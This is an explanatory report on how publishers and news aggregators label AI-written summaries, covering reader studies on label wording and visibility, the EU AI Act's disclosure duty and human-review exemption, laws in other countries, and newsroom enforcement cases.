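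A publisher that labeled everything "AI-influenced" would mislabel its automated summaries, because the term implies that a person stayed in control of the text. Merle, Krueger and Schneider insist that the word should match what the AI did. Their footnote also described "AI-generated" text as having had some human editing, so the result for that label may be more favorable than it would be for text with none. Because everyone saw a label, the experiment did not test whether any of the three words would reduce trust in a publisher compared with no label.

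Even people who are trying to be accurate may describe the same AI work differently. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built an experimental social media feed where people who post AI images record the technique and its purpose, mark the altered area and can attach the original picture. Fifteen creators posted images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. For an AI-enhanced photograph of graves, six creators described the technique as "color recalibration", three chose "visual enhancement", and two chose "audio cleanup", which does not apply to a still picture.

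An aggregator can avoid much of this confusion by having its software list on every label which model wrote the summary, how many items the model received and whether each was a full article or a headline. The software already has this information. It should add that an editor checked the summary only when an editor has recorded doing so.

Another 15 people viewed posts in the experimental feed. In 26 of their 135 ratings, they were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. One viewer wrote that learning about the AI "made me question how real the image was". LeeYouk and Karahalios reasonably conclude that such low trust can be a sign that a label is working. A publisher that judges its labels only by whether trust stays high will end up choosing labels that readers overlook.

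### Whether readers notice

Research on sponsored articles, which are advertisements made to look like news, gives publishers reason to doubt that readers will see a label. University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. Only 17 of 242 people in the first experiment, and 17% in the second, recognised a labelled advertisement as advertising. People were seven times as likely to recognise an article marked "advertising" or "sponsored content" as one marked "brand voice" or "presented by". Like "brand voice", the aggregator's terms "distilled" and "curated" do not plainly tell readers what they are reading.

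A label's position also affected how many people looked at it. Eye tracking showed that 40% looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle of the article. People probably start at the headline and skip what is above it. A four-sentence summary is too short to have a clear middle, so the nearest equivalent may be a line between the headline and the first sentence, though an aggregator would have to test that.

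These experiments are about ten years old. Advertisers gain when readers mistake an advertisement for news, and according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, critics say that some publishers make the labels harder to see to please advertisers. A publisher that fears losing readers' trust by disclosing its use of AI has a similar reason to print the label in small grey type.

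AI labels have done better in tests, but far from perfectly. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports 46% awareness of a text label shown in the first three seconds of a video advertisement. Six of Prajod's 40 participants missed or didn't read a label at the top of the page, even though the researchers had told everyone to read it. In the experiment on wording, 53 of 500 people couldn't correctly identify the label they had seen. Both teams excluded these people from their analysis, so their results describe readers who noticed the label. The average effect on everyone who opens a page is probably weaker.

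### Following the text

Readers reach an aggregator's summaries from different places. Kagi corrected its launch post, but on Product Hunt, a site where companies list new products, it wrote only that Kagi News "distills thousands of world-wide news sources". Someone who arrived from there would have to work out that an AI wrote the summaries. A publisher can easily fix this by using the same disclosure sentence everywhere.

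It is harder to keep a disclosure attached to a summary that moves.

| Where the reader goes | What gets lost | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| From the launch post or app store page to the app | The description of the product, which few people will reread | A line on the front page and a label on each story |
| From a search result straight to one story | Any notice on the front page | A label on each story |
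| From the app to a notification | Everything but the alert's own few words | "AI summary" as the first two words |
| From the story to a shared link | Whatever is not in the preview's title, description or picture | "AI summary" in the description or picture |
| From the site to an outgoing feed | Icons, pop-ups, page layout and buttons | A sentence at the start of each item's text |
| From the feed to another company's app | Possibly the sentence too, if the app trims the text | Terms that require other apps to keep it |

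Sponsored articles show how easily a label can be lost when a link is shared. Amazeen and Vargo (2021), in *Sharing Native Advertising on Twitter*, examined 1,527 cases from leading American news publishers. The publishers regularly labelled the advertisements on their own websites, but more than half of the preview cards that appeared with links on Twitter had no label. In Nieman Lab's *Researchers looked at nearly 3,000 native ads across five years* (2022), Michelle Amazeen argues that publishers, not the people who share the links, should make sure the label survives. That is fair, because a publisher can choose the title and description it supplies for previews, though it has less control over a reader who copies two sentences into a message.

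Feeds can carry a summary far beyond the product that published it. Kagi has invited developers to build their own "custom front-ends" for its news data. Developers of the community platform Coves have written software that automatically posts Kagi News summaries to communities. They describe these as "high-quality, multi-source news summaries", which wouldn't tell a community's members that an AI wrote them. Kagi's feed had no AI notice in April 2026, so even a developer who copied every word would have passed on an undisclosed AI summary.

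A label in ordinary words at the start of the text is crude, but it remains in a screenshot. Hidden technical markers can't replace it. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI markers received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the markers. Text can also carry a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that software can detect, but Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* points out that such watermarks are not disclosures because people can't see them.

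In a discussion on Kagi's forum, *I want to be able to opt out of AI slop news*, an employee says that each story on the web has a button for reporting mistakes. Someone reading the same story in another company's app may lose that button too, and may not know whom to contact.

### Three labels for Harbour Bridge

The invented summary about Harbour Bridge could have any of these labels, if an editor had checked it.

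| Label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare | AI-generated |
| With the task and the human review | AI wrote this summary. An editor checked it against its sources before publication. |
| With sources and error reporting | AI wrote this summary from one full article, one short notice and the headline of a third report. An editor checked it against them before publication. See the sources. Report an error. |

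The bare label "AI-generated" is enough for people who avoid AI text, and short enough to fit anywhere. On a summary that an editor has checked, though, it understates the editor's part. Altay and Gilardi found that people who read "AI-generated" assume no journalist was involved, and the term was the least credible of the three that Merle, Krueger and Schneider tested. It also leaves readers unsure whether AI wrote the text, found the picture or translated the headline.

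The second label uses 13 words to answer the two questions that are riskiest for readers to guess at. The Texas television station KXAN uses a similar label, which Nielsen Norman Group reproduces. KXAN's label says that the station's journalists gathered the facts, AI converted the article into another format, and staff edited and approved it. Evidence that such a label protects trust is mixed. A similar explanation removed the penalty for Altay and Gilardi's headlines, but Prajod's detailed labels, which also promised human review, did worse than a single line. The second label is much closer in length to the single line, and it has no sentence about the publisher's values.

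The label also has to be true. An editor who had compared the summary with its sources would have cut the claim that councillors put off repairs to save money, because the *Ledger* had supplied only a headline. If that claim is still there, a label saying that an editor checked the summary makes matters worse, because it gives readers a false reason to trust the claim.

The third label is the only one that helps a reader find the weak point. Someone who learns that the model had only a headline from one of its sources has a reason to doubt a detailed accusation that cites it. Adding the sources may also reduce the loss of trust, as Toff and Simon's list of links did. The drawback is length. The summary is only 60 words long, about the same as one of Prajod's detailed labels, and a label of that size would look absurd above it. The first two sentences could stay visible while the links open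 the rest. The aggregator Pulse Augur does something similar. On its summary of Prajod's eye-tracking paper, one line names the model, gives the number of sources as one and links to a page called "How we write summaries".

Most automated aggregators couldn't honestly use the second or third label, because nobody reads their summaries before publication. Their label should read, "AI wrote this summary. Nobody checked it before publication." The second sentence is needed because readers who trust a publisher may assume that somebody checked. If editors read a sample each week, the publisher can explain that on its "about" page, but it can't put "reviewed by editors" on the summaries they didn't read. If a second model compared the text with its sources, the label can mention an automated check but shouldn't describe the summary as "verified".

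AI Digests, a one-person news site, is unusually frank in its "about" material, which says it has "no fact-checking team and no multi-person editorial review". But this notice is for the whole site, not a label on each story.

Publishers will worry that such a sentence drives readers away, and neither Prajod's team nor Merle, Krueger and Schneider tested one. But it may put off few more readers than the bare label does, because many people who see "AI-generated" probably already assume that nobody checked the text. Readers who don't assume this need the admission more than any other part of the label. In a notification, which has no room for two sentences, "Unchecked AI summary" would be enough.

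## When do laws and newsroom rules require disclosure?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required publishers with readers in the EU to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most other countries have no comparable rule for news, and newsrooms' own rules bind only the people who write for them.

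### The duty in the AI Act

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides to use an AI system and what to use it for. For an AI summary, that is normally the aggregator or newspaper. A journalist following an employer's instructions is not the deployer, nor is the company that supplies the model. Article 50(2) separately requires suppliers such as OpenAI to mark their models' output so that software can detect it, but those marks don't replace the publisher's label.

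The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the law. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50(4) means, but national authorities will probably follow the guidelines until the Court rules.

Under the guidelines, a company outside the EU is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will read its AI text. Kagi is an American company, but it offers its news in 25 languages and can almost certainly foresee having European readers. A company isn't covered if its text reaches Europe only through channels it can't foresee or control.

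"Matters of public interest" includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that people may want to debate. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The invented summary about Harbour Bridge would clearly count. Football scores and celebrity gossip are harder to classify. Piasecki and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody can reliably predict which stories will attract public interest, and suggested that always labelling AI news might be simpler. Always labelling is a good policy for an aggregator, because software that sorts stories by public interest will sometimes make mistakes.

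The rule also applies only to published text, meaning text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read, even if they have to subscribe. It therefore doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. It also doesn't seem to cover a summary that an app writes when a single reader taps a button, but it probably does if the app stores the summary and shows it to everyone who taps later.

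Readers must be able to notice the disclosure by the time they first see the text, without clicking on anything. The Commission rules out notices that people can easily miss, such as those in terms of use or beneath layers of menus. A notice on an "about" page would almost certainly fail this test, and so would Google Discover's hidden notice. But the law doesn't require much detail, so a clear "AI-generated" label at the top of a summary would be enough, even without any mention of whether someone checked the text.

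Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face one of up to €60,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether the company intended it.

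Publishers don't have to label AI text that they published before 2 August 2026, but they must label anything published on or after that date, even if they generated it earlier. The Kagi News feed didn't break this rule when it carried no AI notice in April 2026, but it would need one now.

### What counts as human review

The exemption has two conditions, and a publisher must meet both.

1. The text has undergone human review or editorial control.
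2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor actually uses their power to approve, change or reject the text. The European Commission doesn't count spelling and grammar checks, automated review, quick approval without real engagement, or the mere existence of an editorial policy. Using a second model to compare a summary with its sources may catch errors, but it doesn't qualify the summary for the exemption.

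A publisher can also lose the exemption if AI makes substantive changes to the text after an editor has approved it. If an editor approves a summary in English and software translates it into 24 other languages without human review, the translations would probably need labels even though the English version wouldn't, because the Commission's example of an exempt translation is one that a person has reviewed. The same problem arises when software shortens an approved summary into a notification.

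Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. According to the Commission's guidelines, the public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of the person or organisation responsible. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), which describes a study of how newsrooms apply the rule, notes that the law itself doesn't appear to require this.

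The EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of steps for complying with Article 50, prompted a dispute over how publishers should prove that they reviewed a text. An early draft called for publishers to keep records that included the date of each approval and a reference to the final version. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that this could let governments indirectly supervise editorial decisions. They argued that media outlets that are legally responsible for what they publish should be presumed to exercise editorial control.

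The unions got much of what they wanted. The final code lets media companies covered by the European Media Freedom Act rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Other companies that sign must have a written review policy and name the person responsible, but they don't have to document each check. This protects newsrooms from intrusive inspections but makes it harder for an authority to establish whether anyone read a particular summary.

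As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the part of the code that covers publishers and other deployers. They included the Lithuanian news companies Delfi and 15min and several Greek news sites, but not Kagi. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, and can expect authorities to ask them for more information about how they comply.

### Three products under the rule

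Suppose that three companies publish AI summaries about politics and public services to readers in the EU.

| Product | Has a person checked the text? | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic aggregator | No | Yes |
| Aggregator whose editor checks a sample | Only the sampled summaries | Yes, except perhaps on those the editor checked before publication |
| Newspaper whose editor approves every summary | Yes, if the approval involves a real check | No |

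A fully automatic aggregator clearly has to disclose. It could meet one of the two conditions by naming a director who accepts legal responsibility for every word, but it would still fail the other, which is human review before publication. Correcting errors that readers report doesn't count as that review. The Commission lists a website that posts AI articles about EU policy with no deliberate human review as an example of a publisher that must disclose.

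**The aggregator that samples its output** has a better argument for the exemption. Suppose it publishes 400 summaries a day and its editor checks 20 of them against their sources before publication. Those 20 probably qualify. The other 380 probably need labels, because the guidelines describe control that an editor exercises in practice, and an editor can't exercise judgement over a summary without seeing it. The company might argue that the editor controlled all 400 because the editor could have rejected any of them. A court could accept that argument, since Article 50(4) doesn't define "editorial control". If the editor checks the sample only after publication, none of the 400 should qualify.

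The company would be safer labelling all 400 stories and adding a line to the 20 that the editor had checked, saying so. This would also be more useful to readers, who would otherwise see a few stories without labels and not know why.

The newspaper can leave out the label. The Commission's examples of the exemption include almost this case, an AI summary of an article produced under the editor-in-chief's control, with the newspaper's publisher holding editorial responsibility. It is unclear how careful the editor has to be. An editor who approves 60 summaries in an hour has one minute for each, while most people need two or three minutes to read a 600-word article. At that speed, the editor can correct awkward sentences but can't compare each summary with its source, so the approval starts to look like the cursory kind that doesn't qualify for the exemption.

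Whether the newspaper must disclose is also less certain if it buys finished summaries from a supplier. A company that only passes on AI text made by others, without deciding how they use AI, isn't a deployer, so the duty would fall on the supplier. The European Commission expects deployers to take reasonable steps, such as contracts with distributors, to keep their labels attached, but it only encourages distributors to preserve them.

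### Does the exemption leave readers uninformed?

Article 50(4) never requires the newspaper to tell readers that AI wrote its summaries. Piasecki and colleagues, who ran the Dutch reader survey, argue that this misses the purpose of disclosure. They say that fact-checking a text doesn't change who wrote it, and that readers should be able to choose between human and AI authors. They would waive disclosure only when a journalist had substantially transformed the AI text, and paraphrasing wouldn't count as substantial.

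They also worried that almost everything a media company publishes is under some kind of editorial control, so the rule would cover very little if the exemption were read broadly. The 2026 guidelines largely resolve this concern by requiring a real check of the substance, but they don't resolve the objection about choice.

The Media and Journalism Research Center points out that an unlabeled article may have been written by a person, fall outside the rule, or be exempt. It concludes that nobody outside a newsroom can tell whether a publisher is complying, because that depends on what happened before publication. For this reason, the center did not accuse particular publishers or use AI detectors in its study. The law also does not require publishers to explain their practice in a public AI policy, although Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers have one.

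The exemption is defensible because it rewards publishers for paying someone to check the text, which prevents more errors than a label does. Not disclosing AI use is also much easier to justify morally when an editor really takes responsibility for the text. But the law could have kept the incentive to check text and still informed readers by requiring publishers of reviewed text to use a label that mentions both the AI and the editor, which is currently optional.

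### Laws outside the EU

As introduced in early 2026, New York's proposed FAIR News Act would require news organisations to put a disclaimer on content that generative AI had substantially created. It would also require an employee with editorial control to review that content before publication, whereas a publisher in the EU can choose between reviewing the text and labelling it. Organisations would also have to tell their own journalists how they use AI.

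China's labelling measures have applied to AI-generated text since 1 September 2025. The text must carry a visible notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, and the file's data must include a hidden marker. People who post AI-generated material online must declare it. The measures are stricter about disclosure than the EU's rules because they do not exempt text that an editor has reviewed, but they belong to a system in which the state also controls what the news may say.

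South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to tell users about the AI and to label what it generates. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The duty doesn't cover people and businesses that only use someone else's AI tool in their work, so a newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is probably not covered. A company whose product is an AI news service may be.

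No US federal law specifically requires labels on AI-written news, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices.

A paid news app that advertised "our editors' daily briefing" when it had no editors would fit this test well. Good Daily's claim that local people produced its AI newsletters is another strong candidate, because it was a false statement about the product. An app with no statement about who wrote its summaries is a much harder case. The FTC would have to show that reasonable readers assumed a person wrote the news, which gets harder as AI summaries become common. The constitutional protection of the press also makes regulators cautious about anything close to editorial content. The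 FTC is therefore more likely to act against a publisher's false advertising than against a missing label on a story.

### What newsrooms require

News organisations' own rules differ in whether they restrict AI, require a person to check its work, or require disclosure. The Associated Press, a news agency, told its journalists in 2023 to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material and not to use such tools to create publishable content. A newsroom that follows a rule like that has no AI-written text to label. The BBC chose both checking and disclosure for a 2025 trial of "At a glance" summaries, short bullet-point lists that AI drafted from BBC articles. Journalists used a single approved prompt and edited the results, and the BBC promised to tell readers that AI was used.

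In August 2026, the *Financial Times* put a note on a Harvard professor's column because the professor had used AI to condense it. According to Tobitt, the newspaper's code forbids using generative AI to write article text or other material for readers, except in unusual circumstances and with approval. The note recorded a breach of that ban, unlike a label that lets a newspaper publish AI text openly.

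The *Wall Street Journal* published Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-assisted column without a disclaimer and then defended the decision. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes this as permission for opinion writers to use AI without disclosing it. Opinion editor Paul Gigot said that what mattered was whether a piece reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. He said nobody could doubt that the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

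Gigot's test makes sense for an opinion column, where a known person puts a reputation behind an argument. It can't justify an unlabelled news summary, which has no author whose genuine opinion it could be. The *Journal* has a different standard for its own journalism, including AI summaries of its articles. A journalist reviews work that includes AI before publication, a rule that resembles the EU exemption. The *Journal* also lists transparency among its values, but readers can't tell from that which items will have a label.

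### How newsrooms enforce their rules

In March 2026, the Australian news site Crikey removed an article about ethical influence by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political adviser, after an AI professor complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to check the sense and spelling, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve the phrasing, but not to write the piece. Crikey's guidelines prohibited any use of AI, so it also took down three earlier articles in the series. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that nobody had sent Tarnawsky the guidelines beforehand.

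Another Australian publication, *The Saturday Paper*, had a similar ban and had published a different article by Tarnawsky. It kept the article online and, as Tobitt reports, added a note that the author had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus. Adding a note serves readers better than removing the article, because they can still read it and judge it for themselves. Removal makes more sense when an article's facts are unreliable, and nobody had shown that Tarnawsky's were.

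The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* had a case of AI fabrication in May 2026. Its rules allowed AI for research and summaries but not for writing articles. A journalist used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received the article and made up the results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. Its sensible rule that a journalist must process whatever the AI produces didn't stop the invented experts from reaching readers.

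In all these cases, the publisher enforced its own rules and chose the penalty. At the US politics site Politico, the AI rules were part of a union contract, so journalists could enforce them. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing certain AI tools, and to have people oversee AI that it used for newsgathering. Politico published AI-written live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, and later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union filed a grievance, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated both requirements.

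The ruling is important because an independent person, not the publisher, decided whether the oversight was adequate. But the contract protected the journalists, so a reader misled by a live summary couldn't have brought the case, and the company's duty to notify its staff didn't extend to the public.

### An aggregator without a newsroom

Most newsroom rules don't apply to a company that has software engineers but no journalists. Such a company has no code of conduct unless it writes one, and no newsroom union to file a grievance. Press councils, which judge complaints about journalism, differ in their rules on AI labels, and many can consider complaints only against publishers that have agreed to take part.

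| Rule | Does it reach an automated aggregator? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company foresees readers in the EU |
| New York's FAIR News Act | Not unless it becomes law, and then only if the aggregator counts as a news organisation |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, if it offers the service to the public in China |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably, if it offers Korean users an AI service |
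| US law on deceptive practices | Yes, but silence alone may not be a breach |
| Another company's newsroom code | Only through a contract |

A newspaper that buys summaries from an aggregator can set labeling rules in the contract. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier, King Features, and some of the books on it didn't exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI, and nobody in the newsroom had reviewed it. The *Sun-Times* then required licensed editorial material to meet the newspaper's standards and to be clearly identified as coming from a third party. An aggregator selling to the newspaper would have to accept those terms. An aggregator that takes free RSS feeds and publishes in its own app has no newspaper customer to set such terms.
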